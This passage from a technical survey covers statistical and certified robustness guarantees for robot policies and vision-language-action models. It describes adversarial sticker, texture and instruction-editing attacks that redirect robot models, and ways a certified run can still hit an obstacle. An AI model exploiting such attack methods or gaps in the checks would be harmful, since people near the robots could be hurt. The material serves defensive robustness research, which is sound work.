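A Clopper–Pearson bound needs test runs that played no part in training. PAC-Bayes bounds let an engineer train on a set of environments and still obtain a guarantee from the same set. They apply to a probability distribution over policies, from which the robot draws one at random. The engineer chooses a distribution P_0 before seeing the N environments and a final distribution P afterwards. If each run has a cost between 0 and 1, a common form of the bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

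expected cost in new environments ≤ average cost in training + √( (KL(P‖P_0) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N ).

KL(P‖P_0) measures how far training moved the distribution from its starting point. It is zero if P = P_0 and grows as P specialises to the training data.

Suppose the arm fails in 10% of 1,000 training kitchens, KL is 10 and δ is 0.01. The square-root term is 0.097, so the failure rate in new kitchens is guaranteed to be at most about 20%. If the engineer instead trained on 500 kitchens and saw 50 failures in the other 500, the Clopper–Pearson limit at the same confidence would be about 14%. A PAC-Bayes bound is therefore more attractive when there are too few environments to set half of them aside, or when the engineer wants to optimize the guarantee directly during training.

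*PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) chooses policies that minimise the bound. Its examples include neural network policies that use depth images, and its hardware tests flew a small drone, the Parrot Swing, through different arrangements of obstacles. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020) fine-tunes imitation-learned policies on a fresh set of environments to bound their expected cost in new ones. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) adds generative models, which supply prior knowledge for the bound, to make better use of a small number of real environments.

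All of these guarantees require the new environments to come from the same distribution as the old ones. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) therefore treats how the data were generated as central to whether such a guarantee is meaningful.

### An acceptance test for unknown policies

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence bounds to test policies whose vendors disclose nothing about them, so the tester can only send observations and receive actions. It tests twelve policies, one from each of four reinforcement-learning algorithms on each of three simulated tasks. In one task, a four-legged walker has to respect a speed limit. In the other two, a point-shaped robot and a car have to reach goals while avoiding hazards.

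A run fails if the robot doesn't complete its task or if its total safety cost exceeds 100. Checking only task completion can miss most failures, as with one walking policy that failed its task in only 1.5% of runs but exceeded the safety cost limit in 99.8%.

For each kind of noise, every policy faced nine combinations of sensor and action perturbations, with 10,000 episodes per combination. It passed a combination if the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its failure rate was at most 5%. GS and colleagues wanted 90% confidence that all nine limits were correct, so they allowed each limit an error probability of 0.1/9, or about 1.1%. With this correction, a policy passes a combination with up to about 450 failures.

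Only the policies trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that penalises safety costs, passed any of the nine combinations. The table shows how many they passed.

| Task | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Bounded "adversarial" noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Point robot | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Car | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The car did not pass without noise but passed under some perturbations. Its observed failure rate was 4.60% without noise and 4.43% in one of the passing cases, so the difference probably reflects chance. The passes also depend on the generous safety budget. If the budget is set to 25, the cost limit used to train the TRPO-Lagrangian policies, the average upper limit for the point robot under bounded noise rises from 3.3% to 47.5%.

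Their reward bounds are much less informative. The point robot had a mean reward of 21.7 without noise, but the guaranteed lower bound on its mean was −278. They used Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin is proportional to the range of possible rewards. A margin of 300 points after 10,000 episodes implies that they assumed a range of about 20,000.

GS and colleagues also calculate that showing a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three. They suggest adding runs only while a pass still looks possible, but the ordinary confidence interval isn't valid for tests run this way. If a policy's true failure rate is just over 5%, a tester who checks at 45, 77, 105 and 132 runs and stops at the first pass will wrongly accept it about 20% of the time, instead of 10%. For tests that may stop early, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*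 recommends a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remain valid however often the tester checks the results.

### Random noise and chosen attacks

For the "adversarial" column, GS and colleagues describe no search for harmful perturbations. They limit the size of each perturbation and state that they draw all random noise independently in each episode. The results also don't look like a worst case. Uniform sensor noise of size 0.05 made the walker fail in 91% of runs, while bounded perturbations of up to 0.06 made it fail in only 3%. If both sizes use the same scale, an attacker with the larger limit could imitate the uniform noise and do at least as much damage. Either the scales differ or the perturbations were far from the most harmful ones. In both cases, the passes establish only a failure rate under the perturbations that the test generated, not protection against an attacker.

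More runs can't close this gap. Suppose the arm's camera image has 100,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and the arm hits the box whenever the image shifts by more than 0.5 along one particular direction in the space of images. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel has a total length of about 16, but its component along that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.05. A shift of 0.5 is therefore ten standard deviations, which has a probability of about 10^−23 per image. Three million noisy runs would almost certainly all succeed, but an attacker who knows the direction can cause a collision by changing each pixel by less than half a brightness level on a 0–255 scale.

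A certificate based on sampled noise bounds the average failure rate over one distribution of perturbations, whereas a worst-case certificate must hold for every perturbation in the threat model. Randomized smoothing can derive a worst-case bound from samples only because the robot adds the noise itself.

### Testing with attacks

Engineers can also run the trials with the strongest attack they know. If the arm withstands it in each of 300 runs, they can claim with 95% confidence that this attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. A stronger attack may still exist, just as the digit classifier had an error that only an exhaustive search found.

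The test is more conclusive when the attack works. If the attack causes a collision in 150 of 300 runs, we can be 95% confident that the worst-case failure rate is at least 45%.

If the attacker has only a few options, the engineer can test them all. Suppose a known sticker can be in any of 400 positions on the table and stays there for the whole run. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1% at all 400 positions, the engineer needs about 900 runs without a failure at each position, or 360,000 in total. If the attacker can move the sticker at each of 100 steps, there are 400^100 possible sequences, which is too many to test.

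### When conditions change

Even without an attacker, a bound based on past runs may not hold if the environment changes. GS and colleagues tested two rearrangements of the car's surroundings. The one they call mild raised the TRPO-Lagrangian policy's failure rate from 4.6% to 18.9%, and another policy's from 19.5% to 90.9%.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend conformal calibration to cases where the distribution of trajectories changes after calibration. They assume a limit ε on the statistical distance between the old and new distributions. If this is the total variation distance, no event's probability can rise by more than ε. An engineer who wants 95% coverage despite a shift of ε = 0.02 therefore calibrates for 97%, which takes at least 33 runs instead of 19. At ε = 0.05, the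 calibration would have to cover 100% of runs, which no finite threshold can guarantee.

One experiment tested the method on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 60 feet. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in the test data. The target coverage was 80%, and ε was 0.142. In 50 repetitions with 2,000 calibration runs each, only the robust version of the method achieved the target.

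In this example, they could estimate ε because they had created both distributions. They acknowledge that for a real robot, ε is often not known exactly and the designer chooses its value. Measuring ε requires runs under the new conditions, and an engineer with enough of those runs can calibrate on them directly.

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Lindemann and colleagues also describe, needs no ε. It raises the threshold after an error and lowers it slightly after each success. Over a long time, the share of errors approaches the target, whatever the conditions. But this gives no guarantee for any particular run, because the errors may all come in the hour after someone changes the lamp.

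In principle, a limit on the statistical distance can also cover attacks. For a smoothed policy, the engineer can prove the limit instead of assuming it. If the attacker's total budget is 5% of the noise's standard deviation, the distance is at most 0.02 by the total variation formula given earlier. Without such a proof, the attacker may be able to change every run, which would make the distance 1 and leave the calibrated threshold with no guarantee.

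## What has been certified for large vision-language-action models?

A robot arm meant to follow spoken requests in any kitchen will probably use a vision-language-action model (VLA) such as OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters. The controllers in the ARCH-COMP benchmarks have at most 1,000 neurons, and bounds that loosen at every layer become too loose to be useful long before the end of a network as large as OpenVLA. Most proofs about cameras also need a model of the scene, and no one has a model that covers every kitchen. VLAs take a sentence as input too, and a limit on pixel changes has no obvious equivalent for words. Some VLAs, such as π0, generate each action chunk from random numbers, so the same image can produce different chunks.

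The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists certified robustness for these models as an open challenge, because their decisions form a sequence and depend on several kinds of input.

Methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs, such as randomized smoothing, can still work. Seferis and colleagues say that randomized smoothing usually needs 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which they consider impractical for VLAs. At the speed they measured, processing 100,000 copies would take about an hour, so the 100 images of a ten-second carry would take more than four days. They show that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies can be enough, but the certified radius is then smaller. Policy smoothing doesn't need this many copies per image, but the perturbation budgets it certifies are far too small to cover a sticker.

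### Two methods called RobustVLA

Most work on robust VLAs changes how the models are trained and measures the effect. Two 2025 papers use the name RobustVLA for different methods of this kind.

In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested existing models under 17 disturbances to images, instructions, actions and surroundings. Action noise was the most damaging. Noise at 2.5% of the permitted maximum cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and 5% cut it to zero. Their training method searches for the action noise that most increases the model's training error and trains the model to withstand it. It also trains the model to give the same action when an image or instruction changes but its meaning does not. On the simulated LIBERO tasks, this raised average success under the 17 disturbances by 12.6 percentage points for π0 and 10.4 for OpenVLA.

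These are averages over disturbances that the researchers chose, so an attacker may find a worse one. Guo and colleagues found their "worst-case" action noise with a gradient search, which may miss the true worst case. The search looks for the noise that most increases the training error, which they use as a stand-in for failure.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, continue a model's training by reinforcement learning, with one penalty on its sensitivity to the observation and another on abrupt changes between training updates. They do prove theorems. With observation errors of up to ε_s, they bound the reward lost relative to an expert by a constant times

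H · L_r · L_f^H · (ε_offline + λε_s).

Here H is the horizon, L_f and L_r limit how fast the next state and the reward can change, ε_offline is the initial distance between the model and the expert, and λ is the model's greatest sensitivity to the observation. With L_f = 1.05 and H = 100, the factor H · L_f^H is about 13,000, although the total reward over 100 steps can't exceed 100. The reward in this setting also jumps from 0 to 1 when the robot reaches its goal, so no finite L_r can limit how fast it changes.

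The training also doesn't establish a value for λ. It penalises average sensitivity over sampled observations and caps the penalty, so any sensitivity beyond the cap adds no further penalty. The theorems explain why the two penalties might help but don't certify any run.

### Hiding a sticker without finding it

CertVLA (Lu and colleagues, August 2026) certifies runs against the sticker attacks described earlier, which change one region of at most P × P pixels. It builds on PatchCleanser, a 2022 method for image classifiers.

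If the engineer knew where the sticker was, the computer could paint over it. Since nobody knows, the computer tries a fixed grid of square masks large enough that at least one of them must hide the whole sticker. Suppose each mask is M pixels wide and starts s pixels after the previous one. The last mask to start at or before the sticker's left edge starts at most s − 1 pixels before it. At least M − s + 1 pixels of that mask therefore remain, and they hide the sticker if

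P ≤ M − s + 1.

The same argument applies vertically. For a 38-pixel sticker, masks 75 pixels wide can start 38 pixels apart, because 75 − 38 + 1 = 38.

The computer still has to choose which masked image to use. It takes one masked image as a candidate, adds each mask of the grid in turn as a second mask, and compares the resulting actions with the candidate's action. It accepts the candidate only if all of those actions are close enough to the candidate's.

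In an invented example with three masks, only mask 2 hides the sticker. The numbers measure how far the action changes when the computer adds a second mask, and the limit is 1.2.

| Candidate image | Add mask 1 | Add mask 2 | Add mask 3 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask 1 | 0 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| Mask 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mask 3 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |

When the candidate is mask 1 or mask 3, the sticker controls the action until mask 2 hides it. The computer therefore rejects both candidates and executes the action from the image with mask 2.

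The proof uses the fact that, for every candidate, one of the second masks hides the sticker completely. The doubly masked image then contains nothing the attacker chose, so the model gives the same action as it would for the unattacked image under the same two masks. An accepted candidate is close to the actions for all the second masks, so it is close to this one even if we don't know which mask hides the sticker.

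A simpler check would compare the action from the unmasked image with the action under each single mask. If they all agreed, the same argument would work with far fewer evaluations. But any sticker that changes the action would make this check fail, leaving the robot with no action to take. The first mask can cover the sticker before the comparison.

### How close is close enough?

Exact agreement would be too strict for continuous commands, so Lu and colleagues define a distance between two action chunks. They divide the difference in each command by the largest possible difference from the candidate's value, then average over all commands that the robot will execute. For example, if a command ranges from −1 to 1 and the candidate's value is 0.5, the largest possible difference is 1.5, so a second value of 0.2 is at a distance of 0.3/1.5 = 0.2.

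Some masks change the action more than others even without an attack. Hiding the gripper usually matters more than hiding a corner of the table. The computer therefore divides each distance by a typical value for that pair of masks, namely the 95th percentile over a set of clean runs. If z_{q,i,j} is the result for query q, candidate i and second mask j, the score of a whole run is

S = max_q min_i max_j z_{q,i,j}.

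For each candidate, the inner maximum finds the second mask that disagrees with it most. The minimum selects the best candidate, and the outer maximum selects the worst query in the run. A run passes if S is at most a threshold τ. In the example, the query contributes 0.9.

Conformal calibration on other clean runs sets τ, but the proof holds for any τ. A larger τ only loosens the standard for "close".

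If every query in a run passes, the theorem guarantees that every executed action chunk is close to one that the model would have chosen from a doubly masked image without the attack. This holds against an adaptive attacker because the computer repeats the check on every image the robot receives. Unlike frame certificates for a recorded run, these checks run along whatever path the robot takes. They need no model of the physics, but the guarantee doesn't cover the results of the actions.

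### Thousands of evaluations for one action

With K masks, the computer may need to evaluate the unmasked image once, K images with one mask and K² with two, for a total of 1 + K + K² evaluations. A finer grid allows smaller masks, which hide less of the scene but require more evaluations. The table shows this trade-off for a 38-pixel sticker in a 224 × 224-pixel image.

| Grid | Mask width in pixels | Share of the image one mask hides | Most evaluations per query |
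|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 100 | 20% | 91 |
| 5 × 5 | 75 | 11% | 651 |
| 8 × 8 | 61 | 7% | 4,161 |

In tests with a fixed sticker size, finer grids raised both the success rate and the share of certified runs for OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA. Allowing for larger stickers lowered both.

The computer drops a candidate at its first failure and stops at the first candidate that passes. With 64 masks and no attack, it may need only 66 evaluations. If the sticker is under mask 30 alone, the computer first has to reject 29 candidates, which brings the total to about 965 evaluations. At 0.1 seconds each, that takes 97 seconds, for a chunk of actions that might last one second. An attacker who can't change the arm's action may still be able to make it wait up to seven minutes for each chunk. The evaluations within a query don't depend on one another, so an owner with enough graphics cards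 could run many at once.

Certification is harder with two cameras because a sticker that both see appears at a different place in each image, and the proof needs one combination of masks that hides it in both. With 64 mask positions per camera, covering every pair of positions would take 4,096 combinations and raise the worst case to almost 17 million evaluations.

### A certified run that hits the box

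Lu and colleagues assume that a run completes the task if all its actions are close enough. The robot can check during a run whether its actions are close enough, but not whether this assumption holds. Lu and colleagues therefore keep the two claims separate, which they say makes the logic transparent and stops readers from confusing measured success with certification.

The assumption can fail. Suppose the sticker is on the box and makes the model act as if the box weren't there, so the candidate action is "straight ahead". With a second mask elsewhere in the image, the sticker still works and the action doesn't change. The mask that hides the sticker is larger than the sticker and hides the box too, so the model again goes straight ahead. Every check gives the same action, so the run is certified, and the arm drives the cup into the box. The theorem still holds, since the action matches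 what the model would do with the box hidden.

*MRCert* (2026) warns of a related problem with image classifiers. If a classifier is already wrong without an attack, an attacker can produce an image that gets a certificate for a wrong answer.

Lu and colleagues tested several models with randomly placed masks. Good results make the assumption more plausible on average, but an attacker chooses where the sticker goes and therefore which object the mask hides.

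Averaging over commands can also hide a large error in a single command. If the robot executes eight actions with seven commands each, the distance is an average over 56 numbers. Fully opening a closed gripper for one of the eight steps changes that average by only 1/56, or about 0.018, so any larger tolerance allows the arm to drop the cup.

The proof also treats the model as a fixed function of its input. For π0, this holds if the computer uses the same random numbers for every evaluation in a query. If it draws new ones each time, the executed action is close to one that the model could have produced without the attack, but the model might produce that action only rarely.

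Some physical effects extend beyond the masked square. A bright sticker may cause the camera to darken the whole image, and its shadow may fall on the table. As the wrist camera moves from 20 cm to 10 cm away, a sticker that was 38 pixels wide becomes about 76 pixels wide. The guarantee then no longer applies, but the computer cannot detect this because it never measures the sticker.

### Measured results

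Lu and colleagues tested four models in simulation on four groups of ten LIBERO tasks. A run counts as certified if the robot completed the task and every query in the run passed. The texture attacks repaint an object's surface instead of adding a sticker.

| Model | Success, stickers | Certified, stickers | Success, textures | Certified, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.00% | 82.50% | 70.25% | 56.25% |
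| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.00% | 94.00% | 78.00% | 76.75% |
| π0 | 83.50% | 61.75% | 84.00% | 62.50% |
| π0.5 | 90.75% | 76.50% | 94.50% | 88.50% |

Some results were weaker than the averages. On the tasks about spatial relations, π0 completed 82% of its runs under sticker attacks, but only 36% were certified. On the longest tasks, texture attacks reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 40%.

They also tested π0.5 on a real arm, with ten trials in each condition. The model succeeded nine times without an attack, four times with a sticker, and six times with the sticker and the defence. Three of those last six runs were certified. A defence with no effect would still show an advantage of two or more successes about a third of the time. With three certified runs in ten, the confidence interval for the rate of certified success is again wide, from 7% to 65%.

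The main experiments use α = 0.5, so calibration allows the check to refuse up to half of comparable clean runs. A smaller α would let more runs pass but would loosen the tolerance. At α = 0.5, the threshold lies near the median score of the clean calibration runs, so about half of comparable new runs should pass. Yet more than half of the attacked runs were certified in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task group tested with stickers, and the average for OpenVLA-OFT was 94%. A small calibration set could produce a loose threshold by chance, which might explain one or two such results but hardly all of them. The test runs probably differed from the calibration runs in some way that made agreement easier.

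### What another attack could do

Nobody knows in advance whether a run will be certified. By the seventh query, the arm is already holding the cup over the table. If no candidate passes then, CertVLA executes the one with the lowest score so far, without a certificate. Those scores are incomplete because the computer stops evaluating each candidate at its first failure. If the cup is full, stopping gently might be a better fallback.

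This also means the certified rates in the table are not lower limits for other attacks. The theorem covers every allowed sticker, but only in runs that pass the check, and a different sticker may make more runs fail. The choice of attack can also affect results for uncertified defences. With *RECLAIM* (2026), which locates suspicious regions and chooses how to treat them, success ranged from 38% to 55% across four patch attacks.

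PatchCleanser doesn't have this limitation for classifiers. If a clean image gets the correct label under every pair of masks, no allowed patch can change the label, so testing without any attack gives a valid worst-case rate.

A similar test would work for a single query of CertVLA. It would require every candidate to pass on the clean image, not just the best one, which means replacing the minimum over candidates in the formula for S with a maximum. The candidate whose mask hides the sticker would then pass whatever the sticker shows, so the computer would always find an acceptable action. For a whole run, the test would have to hold in every state the attacker could bring about, because the attacker may influence which acceptable action the arm takes, and each choice leads to a different next image. An engineer would again have to enclose all reachable states, this time for a model with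 billions of parameters and a camera that nobody has modelled.

Some attacks fall outside the threat model. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) includes one that adds a second robot arm to the image, which wouldn't fit in a 38-pixel square unless the arm was far away. The paper's defence uses the robot's joint readings as well as the image, and the evidence for it is experimental.

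### Changed instructions

CertVLA assumes that the instruction is genuine, so its guarantee does not cover attacks that alter the instruction. *SABER* (2026) tests such attacks with a program that makes small changes to the letters or words of an instruction, within a fixed limit. Across six models on LIBERO, these changes reduced task success by 20.6% and raised constraint violations by 33%.

*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines a threat model that a certificate could use. The attacker edits the instruction once, before the run starts. The edit must stay within a limit, such as a maximum number of changed characters, and the edited text must still be a valid version of the original command.

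An attack on the instruction is in one respect easier to certify against than an attack on the camera, because the attacker has a finite list of options and can't react during the run. A 40-character instruction of lower-case letters and spaces has about 2,100 variants with one edited character. With a deterministic simulator and model, an engineer could run every variant from one starting state and prove that none causes a collision in that simulator. Two edits give about two million variants, and the proof would cover only that one starting state.

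Seferis and colleagues suggest that randomized smoothing could also be applied to language by adding noise to the text's numerical representation, but they leave changes to letters and words for later work.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tests the closest practical equivalent of a vote. The robot rephrases its instruction several ways, computes an action for each version, and executes the action closest to all the others. This lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 16.8 percentage points even when the original wording was among the versions, so a certificate for such a vote would apply to a less capable robot. The paper attributes the drop to fine-tuning on only one sentence per task, which may make every paraphrase a worse instruction than the original.

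A model whose actions never change with the wording may not be robust, because it may be ignoring the instruction. For example, a robot might still fetch the cup when someone asks for the plate. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) replaced nouns in the instructions given to four robot policies. For two of them, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, this had a limited effect on success in three of the four LIBERO task groups. A useful language certificate therefore has to specify which changes in wording preserve the meaning and which should change the action.

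Certificates for related models do not cover robot actions. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives formulas for how far a property described in words can vary before a model's prediction changes. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies a classifier that flags unsafe inputs against mixed types of perturbation. Such a classifier could screen requests before they reach the arm, but the certificate wouldn't cover what the arm does with the requests that pass.

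### Statistical guarantees and checks on actions

Other 2026 papers use the language of certification for weaker claims. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) studies safety certification in the regulatory sense, which requires a developer to state the conditions under which a car may drive. Its results are measurements rather than proofs, and come from testing Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters, on 15,968 pairs of a driving clip and an attack. The model tolerated more noise before it began to fail in scenes with a stop signal than in lane keeping, but the share of severe failures was about four times as high in the stop-signal scenes. A single noise limit would therefore miss the more dangerous case.

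*Lumos* (2025) calculates Clopper–Pearson intervals for the success rates of vision-language models that answer questions about simulated driving scenes, using 200 random scenes for each requirement. Even if a model answered correctly on all 200, the lower bound on its success rate would be only about 98%, and would apply only to scenes drawn in the same way.

*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) lets OpenVLA-OFT decline to act when all its candidate actions look unsafe. A conformal method sets the threshold for declining, aiming to keep the violation rate below 5%. In repeated tests with different calibration data, the rate stayed below 5% in 86% of tests on one group of tasks and 83% on another. This is consistent with a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026), a similar threshold decides when a helper program may rewrite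 the robot's instruction. This limits harm from the helper's mistakes, but not from an attacker.

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean a check by a learned network, not a formal proof. The network rates each action chunk before the robot executes it, which takes about 0.18 seconds per chunk, and it raised average success on LIBERO from 30.79% to 37.62%. It also let through 2% of the invalid actions in a test set, and there is no guaranteed limit on that share under attack.

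*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) proves an upper limit for all VLAs, whereas a certificate would guarantee a minimum. The limit applies to the sum of two information measures, one for how well the model's actions match the ideal ones and one for how well they withstand an attack. On current models, the limit is about 1,000 nats (roughly 1,400 bits) above the measured sum, so an engineer could still improve both.

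Another option is to check the proposed action, as safety filters do. In *LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a specification in the formal language of the proof checker Lean, stating which actions are valid for a task. A program then selects one of these actions and checks it with exact interval arithmetic before the robot moves. The check covers only what the specification contains, so a path through a box can pass if the language model left the box out.
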